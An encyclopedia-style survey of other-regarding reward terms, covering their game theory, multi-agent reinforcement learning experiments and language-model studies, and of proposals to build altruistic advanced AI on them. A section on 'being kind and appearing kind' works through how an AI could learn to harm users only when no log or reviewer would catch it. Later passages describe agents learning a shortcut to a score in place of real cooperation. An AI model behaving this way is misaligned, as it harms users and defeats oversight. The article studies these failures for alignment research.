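# Other-regarding reward terms as a way to give advanced AI altruistic objectives

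## What an other-regarding reward term is, and the proposal to build AI on it

An other-regarding reward term is a part of an agent's reward that depends on how another individual fares. Researchers who train several artificial agents together use such terms to make the agents cooperate in simulated games. A few writers on AI safety have proposed using them in advanced AI. They suggest that an AI whose reward rose whenever people did well might come to act for people's good, and perhaps to care about it.

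### Reward, policy and social dilemmas

Other-regarding reward terms are used in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, for what it does. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. Over many tries, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that tend to bring high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation the agent can meet.

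The reward function, the code that issues the reward, is usually very short, but it determines much of what the agent becomes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who looks to the human brain for ideas, gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). A program like AlphaZero gets better and better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but if the signs are swapped, it gets better and better at losing. In Othello, that amounts to mastering a different game.

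Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe the simplest method, in which each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings and pursues its own reward. This works very well when one side's gain is the other side's loss. In other settings, good outcomes aren't guaranteed. The best-known failures come from social dilemmas, where each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

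*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of villagers who share a forest. Each villager profits from every extra tree they cut, but the forest survives only if they all hold back. Farmers who routinely give antibiotics to their animals face a similar problem, since the farmer gets the benefit but the resistant bacteria affect everyone. An agent that learns only from its own reward will learn to cut down trees in the shared forest.

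### The altruistic weight

An other-regarding term changes which behaviour pays. In its basic form:

> total reward = own reward + *w* × the other's reward

The altruistic weight *w* sets how much one unit of the other's reward counts relative to one unit of the agent's own. At *w* = 0 the term vanishes and the agent is selfish. At *w* = 1 the agent counts the other's reward the same as its own, so it maximises the sum, and two agents that both have *w* = 1 pursue the same objective. At *w* = 1/2 an agent will give up one unit of its own reward whenever the other gains more than two. A purely altruistic agent has no reward of its own, so only the other's reward remains in the formula, which amounts to letting *w* grow without limit.

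A purely altruistic agent would give up ten units of its own reward to gain one unit for another agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a nearly selfless agent may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair, whereas an agent that weighs the other's reward no more heavily than its own sacrifices its own reward only when that raises their combined reward. For that reason, they ran their experiments with selfish and equal-weight agents.

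Papers write the formula in different ways, so their numbers are easy to misread. Peysakhovich and Lerer use (1 − α) × own reward + α × the partner's reward. Multiplying a whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so *w* = α/(1 − α), and an α of 0.5 is a *w* of 1. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add to each player's payoff a fraction of the whole group's total, including the player's own payoff, and show that this and several rival formulas are equivalent after conversion. Willis and colleagues use transfers, in which each agent keeps a share of its reward and gives the rest to the others. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) points out that when *n* agents each keep 1/*n* and spread the rest evenly, each maximises the group's total, which is again equivalent to *w* = 1.

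### A worked example

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the smallest social dilemmas. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player defects, because defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

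The table gives a player's total reward once the other-regarding term is in place.

| The player | The other | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1/2 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating brings 3 + 3*w* and defecting brings 5, since the other then gets nothing. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when *w* is 2/3 or more. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 5*w* and defecting brings 1 + *w*, so cooperation is at least as good when *w* is 1/4 or more. A player with *w* of at least 2/3 thus never does better by defecting, and game theorists call cooperation dominant in this case (at exactly 2/3, the player is indifferent when facing a cooperator). This threshold is equivalent to each player keeping 60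 percent of their own reward and transferring the rest to the other.

Between 1/4 and 2/3, as the middle column of the table shows, the best response to a defector is to cooperate, and the best response to a cooperator is to defect. Two agents with the same moderate altruism can therefore settle into a pattern where one exploits the other instead of both cooperating, and neither could increase its own reward, including the altruistic term, by changing what it does.

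The amount of altruism needed depends on the game. Apt and Schäfer calculate the lowest level at which the best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In their prisoner's dilemma for *n* players, cooperating has a cost *c* and a benefit *b*, and the required weight, converted into *w*, is *c*/(*b*(*n* − 1)). It falls as the group grows because each act of cooperation helps more people. The required weight rises with group size in a public goods game, where players pay into a common pot, the pot grows by some factor, and everyone gets an equal share. If the pot doubles, four players need a weight of 1/3 and a hundred players need almost 1/2. For the tragedy of the commons, the textbook form of the forest problem, Apt and Schäfer report an infinite level, which means that no *w* below 1 is enough.

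Adding altruism also does not always help. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) studies populations of altruistic and selfish players. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, the altruists can reach an equilibrium that lowers the population's performance by 20 percent. To set *w*, a designer would need to know a good deal about the game and the other players.

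### Reward term, reciprocity and learned motive

An observer cannot tell why two agents cooperate just by watching them do so over many rounds. One possible reason is that each agent's reward function includes the other-regarding term just described.

Cooperation can also benefit an agent that has no such term, provided the other side reciprocates. This can happen with the same payoffs and *w* = 0 if the players meet repeatedly and the partner plays tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's move from the previous round. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), if there is one. It therefore does at least as well by continuing to cooperate when the chance of another round is at least 2/3. The fraction is the same as before because defecting on a cooperator takes 3 from the partner,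 which the altruistic agent's reward function counts with weight *w*, and tit-for-tat makes the selfish agent lose the same amount if there is another round.

From outside, the selfish and altruistic agents look the same until the partner can no longer reward or punish them. The selfish agent then has no reason to cooperate, but the altruistic agent's reward does not change. Willis and colleagues note other weaknesses of reciprocity. A partner who is quietly shirking can be hard to detect, and cooperation tends to unravel backwards from a known last round. As well as reciprocity, Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who made tit-for-tat famous, recommended teaching people "to care about the welfare of others", in a line that Apt and Schäfer quote. An other-regarding term is the closest equivalent that a programmer can write into an agent's reward.

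An other-regarding reward term is still only a reward, and the motive a trained system learns may be different. The reward function is in the training code, and no step of training copies it into the trained network, where the motive is. Byrnes makes this distinction for the human brain in *Social drives 1* (2025). He treats reward as a signal, and a desire as a learned idea that came to seem good as an end in itself because it was active just before the signal arrived. *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives an example in which the two conflict. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Their brain's reward function would rate taking the drug as good, but their learned valuation rates it as bad, and they act on the learned valuation.

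Suppose an agent trained at *w* = 1 to share a simulated orchard with a partner got high reward whenever the partner had plenty of fruit. The agent may have come to want the partner to have fruit, but it may just as well have come to want fruit left hanging on the partner's side, or a high number on the partner's counter. Inside the orchard, all of these motives lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training does not select among them. Presumably, an agent with *w* = 0 and a reciprocating partner might also come to like the partner's success, because that success so often came right before its own reward. An other-regarding reward term is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a motive to benefit others. At most it makes such a motive more likely, and how much more likely is an empirical question.

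### Putting people in the other agent's place

The alignment proposal (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people would want them to) uses the same formula but replaces the other agent with a person. The AI's total reward is its own reward, if it has any, plus *w* times some measure of how the person is doing.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that human happiness should reinforce machines and that they should have no values in their own interest. He withdrew the idea in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). Joshua Hewson of Brown University argued for "kindness" as an intrinsic motivation, meaning a reward that the system works out for itself. His *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) uses one person's reward as the target, and his later *Combining Theory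 of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) uses the rewards of everyone the system knows of. In 2025, Byrnes described a human "Sympathy Reward" that makes a friend's pleasure pleasant. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers whether something like it could be a starting point for the reward function of a future AI that learns the way a brain does.

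Hibbard's machine is the purely altruistic agent, with no reward of its own. The other proposals allow further rewards alongside the altruistic one, so the size of *w* is an open question for them, with the complications already seen in the small games.

A developer who writes the reward function of its own AI can include an other-regarding term without the AI's consent. Willis and colleagues' objection therefore loses its force here. They argue that independent, self-interested agents may have no good reason to adopt such terms, since an agent that does so is no longer simply pursuing its own payoff. It is harder for the developer to supply the number that the term requires. In a simulated game, the other agent's reward is a variable that the programmer can copy into the formula. A person has no such variable, so the developer needs a substitute for it.

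Hibbard modeled his proposal on a mother's love for her children, and Hewson and Byrnes draw mainly on psychology and neuroscience, so none of the three took the idea from the research on games. None of them has trained an advanced system this way either. Hewson lists the lack of experimental validation first among the limitations of his approach, and Byrnes says his latest ideas are new to him and badly need scrutiny. The existing experiments come from the research on games, where researchers added other-regarding terms to the reward functions of small agents and measured how they behaved in shared orchards and prisoner's dilemmas. If those agents cooperated, is that evidence that an AI would be good to a person in the other agent's place?

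## What such terms achieved in multi-agent experiments

In most of the experiments, groups of small agents with an other-regarding term in their reward earned more in total than groups of selfish agents. The size of the gain depended on the term, its weight and the other agents in the game. In some of the highest-scoring groups, one or more agents ended up with nothing.

### Stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the basic formula in the stag hunt, where two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. In their version, a joint hunt pays each player 2, and foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does. The stag gores anyone who hunts alone, and the experimenters varied the penalty for being gored. The game is easier than the prisoner's dilemma because nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts. Selfish players forage because they doubt that their partner will hunt.

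Suppose a lone hunter gets −2. A selfish player who thinks the partner will hunt with probability *p* can expect 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so hunting is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 3/4. Two learners who start out less confident than that will both forage, and each will become less confident still after seeing the other forage. At *w* = 1, a joint hunt counts 4, joint foraging counts 2, and a mismatch counts −1 regardless of who hunts. Hunting is then worthwhile from *p* = 3/8 upwards, because a player who forages now also counts the harm to a partner who hunts alone and is gored by the stag.

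Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a general version of this for two-player stag hunts. More altruism in either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting, and one sufficiently altruistic player is enough to lead a selfish partner to hunt too. Their simulations partly supported these results. Pairs with one agent that weighted both players' rewards equally did almost as well as pairs with two, which matters to a designer who controls only one of the agents.

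Altruists improved coordination less reliably in larger groups. With five players arranged in a star, an altruist at the centre could greatly raise the chance that everyone hunted, but a single altruist had little effect when every player was linked to every other. In the weak-link game, where each player chooses an effort level and the lowest one determines what everyone receives, even five altruists coordinated poorly.

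The experimenters also built stag hunts that agents had to learn by moving around a small grid, and one based on the video game Pong in which both players gained from each hit. Altruism generally helped, but the result depended on the details of the game. In a game about letting plants ripen, one altruist that waited made it easy for its partner to learn to wait too. In another game, the stag chased whichever agent was nearest. During early, random play, that agent kept running into the stag without its partner, so it learned to run away, even if it was an altruist.

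### Guilt and envy

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is stable once the players reach it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied two harder games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and later researchers have reused both many times. Five agents move around a map and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only while somebody keeps a distant body of water free of waste, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that takes 50 from another agent's reward and 1 from its own. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

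Hughes and colleagues took their term from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed that people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. For *N* agents:

> score = own reward − (envy weight ÷ (*N* − 1)) × (sum of the gaps to richer agents) − (guilt weight ÷ (*N* − 1)) × (sum of the gaps to poorer agents)

Calling the two penalties "envy" and "guilt" doesn't imply that the agents have feelings. Because apples arrived at different times, the agents compared running totals in which rewards counted for less as they got older. Each agent could see everyone's total.

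In Cleanup, the guilt term raised the group's total reward well above that of selfish learners. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that eats while the others have nothing is penalized immediately, and the quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean, which makes apples for the others. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the same penalty, the benefit disappeared. The term therefore helped partly by giving the learner an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise show up in its own reward much later.

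Envy worked in Harvest, where one envious agent among five could be enough. That agent fined the others when they overate, and they learned to eat less, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines while they were learning. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

The formula has an unpleasant property that a small example brings out. In a sweep over possible weights, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. They mostly tested the two penalties separately, so combining them here is only an illustration. Take three agents that have earned 10, 2 and 0. The middle agent is 8 behind one and 2 ahead of the other, and its score is

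> 2 − (5/2) × 8 − (0.05/2) × 2 = 2 − 20 − 0.05 = −18.05

If the agent destroys one unit of the richest agent's reward, the gap shrinks from 8 to 7 and its own score rises by 2.5. If it instead helps the poorest agent gain one unit, its score rises by 0.025, a hundredth as much.

The fining beam makes this worse. If the middle agent fires it once at the richest, the three rewards go from 10, 2 and 0 to −40, 1 and 0. The group's total falls from 12 to −39, but the middle agent's score rises from −18.05 to −0.05. In the basic formula, an envious agent puts a negative weight on anyone richer than itself, so an other-regarding term can reward it for harming them.

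Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents learned to press it, though they gained no apples by doing so. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, later gave the full formula to seven agents in a version of Harvest. The groups averaged a total of −1,935 because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

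A different formula avoids the problem. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine altruism and fairness in one expression, which for two agents with positive rewards is

> score = (*α* × own^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × other^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *α* is the weight on the agent's own reward, and *ρ* controls fairness. At *ρ* = 1 the expression is a weighted sum. As *ρ* falls, the poorer agent counts for more, until at the extreme only that agent counts. With *α* = 1/2, rewards of 9 and 1 score 5 at *ρ* = 1 but only 1.8 at *ρ* = −1, while rewards of 5 and 5 score 5 in both cases. Taking reward away from the richer agent never raises the score at any setting, so the agent has no incentive to do it for its own sake.

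Hughes and colleagues counted rewards already collected, and Wei and colleagues also count rewards still to come. Wei and colleagues report that their agents earned higher total rewards, more equally distributed, than either selfish or inequity-averse learners. They credit the altruistic part of the reward with getting agents to contribute to the common good, and the fairness part with making those contributions mutual.

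### High totals and empty hands

Most of these papers measure success by the group's total reward, which doesn't measure how that reward is distributed. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much this measure can miss. They gave each agent a target angle based on social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person prefers to split things with others. The angle compares the average reward of the others with the agent's own. 0° means everything for oneself, 45° means equal amounts, and 90° means everything for the others. An agent loses reward in proportion to how far the actual split is from its target.

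Agents trained in populations of 30, with five drawn at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
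|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned far more than the selfish agents, but a few of them collected most of the reward. McKee and colleagues explain this as a way out of a deadlock. When every agent's objective is for others to receive the reward, some agents still have to collect it, so most specialised in serving the group and a minority in collecting the reward. Mixed populations had less of this problem because some members put more weight on their own reward.

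In the 45° row, agents aiming at equal shares did hardly better than selfish ones in Cleanup. The formula suggests a reason. The angle depends only on the ratio between rewards, so the term takes others' rewards into account without favouring outcomes in which everyone has more. Five agents with one apple each meet the target exactly as well as five agents with a hundred each.

The basic formula also produces unequal outcomes within groups. In a supplementary experiment for *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues added the other agents' rewards to each agent's own and searched for the best weight, which was *w* = 0.85. Totals rose in both Cleanup and Harvest, but in every Cleanup group that scored more than 20, at least one agent finished at or below zero. Eight years later, Mohamed and colleagues found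 similar inequality with a purely benevolent term. Their five Cleanup agents collected 1,530 apples, the most of any group in that comparison, but the poorest agent earned nothing throughout and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning.

Jaques and colleagues excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. The group's total reward in those runs was very high, because four pickers exhaust the trees more slowly than five.

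### Cooperation without regard for anyone's reward

The main proposal of Jaques and colleagues rewards each agent for influence, meaning how much its action changes what another agent is likely to do next. To calculate this, the agent predicts how the other agent would have responded to each of the other actions it could have taken, then compares the average of those responses with the response to what it actually did. The reward increases with the difference and contains no term for how others fare.

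Cooperation still improved. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward learned to stand still unless an apple was available. Other agents that could not see the orchard learned to infer from its movements whether there were apples, and it earned its influence reward because they responded to it. Selfish learners reached totals of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest. The best influence agents reached 392 and 1,073, compared with the 275 and 750 that Hughes and colleagues had achieved with inequity aversion. But the two influence figures come from different versions of the method, and none of the three versions beat inequity aversion in both games.

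In one small test, agents rewarded for influencing others acted in a way that looked kind. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could either open the box or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 percent of runs, because releasing the trapped agent has a large effect on what it does. Locking up a free agent would also have a large effect, so the same reward would presumably encourage that too. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way.

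They argue that the danger is smaller when agents influence each other only through messages, since a listener trained on its own reward can ignore messages that don't help it. In their data, agents influenced by messages more often tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The argument depends on repeated play, in which listeners can learn to ignore a speaker that misleads them.

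As with reciprocity, agents can cooperate, and even free each other from boxes, without a reward function that includes other agents' rewards.

### A weight from human data, and rewards nobody can see

In all the work so far, the researchers set the strength of the social term by trying values and keeping the best. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure it in people instead. They used an existing dataset of forty participants who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and rated their happiness every few rounds. They found a guilt weight of 1.118, which is the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad outcome when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

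Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar game. An agent that chose the lottery received a penalty whenever its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, equal to the guilt weight times the shortfall. People had chosen the safe option for themselves and a partner 48.4 percent of the time. The agents did so 45.9 percent of the time with the human-derived weight, 39.8 percent with a weight of 1, and 10.1 percent with no guilt. Mehta and Shah wanted the agents to resemble people, not to maximise the total. The selfish agents had the highest total (22.7 against 18.4), though the penalty itself may account for part of the gap.

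The match is close, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with a guilt weight of zero, or a strongly negative one. Each setting had a single training run. The units also differ, which seems hard to resolve. The weight measures points of happiness per bad outcome, but in the game it multiplies points of lost payoff, so it is unclear why the same number should be right for both. Luck is a reasonable explanation until somebody repeats the exercise with a better estimate.

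Another weakness is that nearly all the terms described above need the other agents' rewards as input, and outside a simulation those rewards are usually private. Mohamed and colleagues addressed this by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. The agent then applies the same predictor to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. This estimate replaces the true reward in the usual formulas. The agents never see each other's rewards, but they do see each other's observations and actions during training.

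Experiments tested other-regarding reward terms in Cleanup, Harvest and Escape Room. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, three agents must pull a lever, at a penalty of 1 each, so that the other two can leave and receive 10 each. The highest possible total is therefore 17. Selfish learners never pull the lever. The best agents using estimated rewards reached the optimum, as did agents using the true rewards, but the same three agents took the penalty in every round.

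In Cleanup, estimated rewards worked better than true ones for inequity aversion, as long as the agents also estimated what each agent was likely to earn later. Without the estimate of later earnings, a cleaner looks much worse off than an agent that has just eaten an apple, even though the cleaning will soon bring the cleaner apples too. When agents used both estimates, each of the five did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Their total was roughly 12 percent below the 1,530 of the group with the unpaid cleaners. In Harvest, true rewards still gave the highest totals, but one agent got most of the extra.

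The method has two limits. When each agent could see only the part of the map around it, the forecast of later earnings became misleading, and inequity aversion failed. In the other test, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the other three. An agent that judges others by its own reward cannot detect this difference. Groups with estimated rewards still shared more evenly than groups with true ones, but no group, even with true rewards, adjusted its sharing to what the apples were worth to each agent.

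### Selfish partners, weights and the mix of agents

Altruists in a social dilemma are easy to exploit. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may take advantage of a single prosocial agent, and that even in a stag hunt an agent does better by being selfish if its partner won't adapt. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". Guilty agents solved Cleanup only when they made up all or most of the group, since a selfish member can leave the cleaning to the others and incurs no penalty for it.

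How well the terms work also depends on their weights. McKee and colleagues needed a social term twice as strong in HarvestPatch as in Cleanup to get the best totals from their altruists. Mohamed and colleagues found that a strong guilt weight, combined with true rewards, made agents in Cleanup harvest nothing in any trial run, so they had to use a weak weight. Both teams could discover these effects by rerunning the game with different weights.

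Uniform altruists had the highest total in HarvestPatch, but in Cleanup a mixed population earned more than three times as much as they did. Small changes in the mix also mattered. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 60° earned 319, and those with an average of 75° earned 1,939. Results varied widely between populations with the same settings, so the exact ratio means little. An agent that does well with some partners may do badly with others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes the effect of such mixtures on play with unfamiliar partners as under-explored.

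### What the experimenters took for granted

Even where the terms worked, they did so under conditions that the researchers had built into the games.

| Assumption | How it held in the experiments |
|---|---|
| The other's reward is a true number | An apple pays 1, and the game's count of apples and fines is all there is to how an agent fares. |
| The other's reward function is fixed | An agent can change how many apples another gets, but not what an apple is worth to it. |
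| Others can read the reward | Hughes and colleagues showed every agent everyone's running total. Mohamed and colleagues hid the rewards but still supplied what each agent saw and did. |
| The agents have equal power | In Cleanup and Harvest, all agents have the same moves and the same fining beam. |
| The designer controls the agents | The researchers wrote every agent's reward function and trained them all. Even the selfish partners of Peysakhovich and Lerer were learners of the experimenters' own making. |

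## Does the experimental success carry over to advanced AI?

The agents in these experiments cooperated inside games that their trainers had built. An AI that deals with people would act in a world that nobody built for it, so the step from one to the other takes an argument. With a person in the other agent's place, the argument needs six premises:

1. Some quantity that a developer can measure stands for how well a person's life goes.
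2. The AI cannot raise that quantity by changing the person.
3. Raising it leaves the person's own say over their life intact.
4. The objective counts the individuals we want it to count.
5. What the AI learns to do under the other-regarding term, it goes on doing in new situations and at higher capability.
6. What it learns does not depend on the AI and the people around it having comparable power.

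If all six premises are true, an other-regarding term is a good way to get an AI that benefits people. Premises 1 to 4 concern the objective. Even if those are true, premises 5 and 6 could be false, because the term rewards the agent only during training, and what the agent does afterwards depends on what it learned from the reward.

The evidence on premise 5 is mixed. Rewards change the choices that language models make, and the change often carries over to similar situations, but most of the experiments don't show whether an agent wants others to do well or has just learned a simpler way to earn the reward. Hardly anyone has tested premise 6, and the debate about it relies mostly on examples from humans.

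### Being kind and appearing kind

Almost every reward function in use depends only on what an agent visibly does and what then happens in the world. Byrnes calls such functions "behaviorist" in *Reward Function Design*. A function of this type penalises a lie only if something detects it, so the agent can't distinguish being penalised for lying from being penalised for getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable AI to learn to avoid getting caught. Rewards for kindness have the same problem, because a reward from an observer fits both the motive "be kind" and the motive "appear kind when observed".

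The second motive can fit better, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit of reward by cutting a corner that harms a user, and loses 10 if a reviewer notices. If the reviewer notices with probability *q*, cutting the corner brings 1 − 10*q* on average, which is positive when *q* is below 10 percent. Now suppose the reviewer notices half of the cases where there is a log and one in twenty where there isn't. Cutting the corner then brings −4 on average with a log and +0.5 without one, compared with 0 for not cutting it. The AI therefore earns the most reward by cutting the corner only when there is no log, and training pushes it towards that policy. A more capable AI would also be better at recognising or arranging cases without a log.

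In Cleanup and Harvest, the code that issued the rewards recorded every harm one agent did to another. However well the agents played, these experiments therefore could not distinguish agents that were kind from agents that only appeared kind.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes also says why he thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, though he offers no experiment to support this. He imagines an AI that gets reward from the approval of one person, Hugh. Hugh expressed approval every time the AI was rewarded, but the AI may not have been honest every time. How the AI comes across also affects what Hugh does next, which a system that learns by prediction has to track anyway.

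An experimenter can tell two motives apart only by finding a situation in which they lead to different actions. A high score on more tests of the same kind shows only that the behavior continues.

### Rewarding language models for moral choices

The experiments most similar to the orchard experiments use language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, as the players. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues (2024) further trained a language model in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a separate reward function for each moral view. One view was utilitarian, judging actions by the total good they produce. In a two-player game, a utilitarian reward is in effect the basic formula with *w* = 1. Another view was deontological, judging actions by duties and prohibitions. The learned behavior carried over to similar games.

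An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, discuss this work but are not persuaded that the model generalised. They say that the training was long and that the test games closely resembled the training games. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral player in a prisoner's dilemma where the players take turns, then trained GPT-4o to copy those choices. An and Du make a broader version of their second criticism about this experiment. The experiment has less bearing on other-regarding terms, because copying involves no reward for anyone's good.

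For a broader test, An and Du took 680 written dilemmas, each with two options, from a dataset in which human annotators had disagreed about the right choice. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through every dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do), and used its choices as the answer key. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer in the key is to kill him, and the other two answers are to refuse. The three views split on 171 dilemmas, and An and Du used 119 of these for training and 50 for testing.

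They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately on each view. An answer that matched the key earned +3, the other answer −1, and an unclear answer −3. The model also earned 0.3 for each word it used in its reasoning that was on a list of words typical of the view, up to a limit of 2. On the test dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue ethics score never rose above its starting value of 0.586 during training on that view.

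An and Du compute these scores by passing the raw agreement rates through a softmax, a function that can turn a modest lead for one view into a large one, so the scores are not shares of matching answers. They also report each model's best test score from any point in training. The utilitarian model's best score was also its final one, but the deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

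The bonus for vocabulary is a bigger problem, because it rewards the model for sounding like a utilitarian. An and Du reply that the bonus is too small to make a wrong choice worthwhile, and they are right, since a matching answer earns 4 more than the alternative and the bonus is at most 2. But a model can earn both rewards by picking the option in the answer key and reciting the words, and the test would not detect this. The experiment shows that a reward can shift choices in unseen dilemmas from the same dataset, but not why the model makes those choices.

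### A reward for joint success that taught a shortcut

One experiment did distinguish between two explanations. In the game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), two agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can't look up its own unsafe option. It can take a 0.10 penalty to look up the other agent's and post a warning, but it then gives up the chance of a separate reward for answering an easy question. The score averages both agents' results and puts its largest weight on both of them choosing correctly, so the other agent's success counts as much as an agent's own.

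Malenfant used a program called GEPA to revise the models' instructions to raise this score. In each round, the model reviewed its own scored games and proposed new instructions. With Muse Spark 1.1, joint success rose from 22.2 percent to 100 percent, and the share of turns on which an agent paid to look up the other's danger fell from 51.1 percent to 0.3 percent. Malenfant had designed the games so that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions were to take the second best.

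Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed where the danger lay. The table gives joint success in percent.

| Instructions | Best-looking option unsafe | No pattern | Worst-looking option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1, before optimisation | 22.2 | 89.1 | 100 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, optimised | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, optimised, one version | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, optimised, two other versions | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |

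(Muse does better before optimisation once the pattern changes because the best-looking option is then more often safe.)

The Opus rows show the same problem in a real system that the orchard showed in simulation. The same procedure produced all three versions, with the same score and perfect results. In one version, the agents looked up each other's dangers and posted warnings, while in the other two they almost never did. Joint success didn't distinguish the versions until the pattern changed, when the conduct that had earned the reward failed in two of the three.

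The experiment supports only limited conclusions, because GEPA rewrote instructions without changing the network, and Malenfant had planted the shortcut. However, across fourteen openly available models, the larger ones tended to do better after optimisation, and while some of them did so by warning each other, others used the shortcut.

A different way of giving credit did help. Malenfant built sets of games that looked identical to the agents but had different hidden dangers, so no rule based on appearances could win them all. An agent got credit for a lookup only if it beat every alternative in every game of the set. In all five models optimised this way, the agents kept looking up dangers under all three patterns, though the smaller models often failed to use the warnings well. The designer has to know the hidden dangers to build such sets, which is easy in a game.

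### How stable is cooperation in language models?

The next experiments used no other-regarding reward term. They measured how models play after ordinary training, so they can show how well cooperation holds up in such systems, but not what an altruistic reward would add.

Liu, Li and colleagues (*The Memory Curse*, 2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as players saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 percent of its prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, and in 20.6 percent when it could see eighty. A stray defection provokes retaliation, and both stay visible for many rounds when the record is long. Much of the cooperation returned when the researchers replaced the real record with an invented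 one of the same length in which every player had cooperated.

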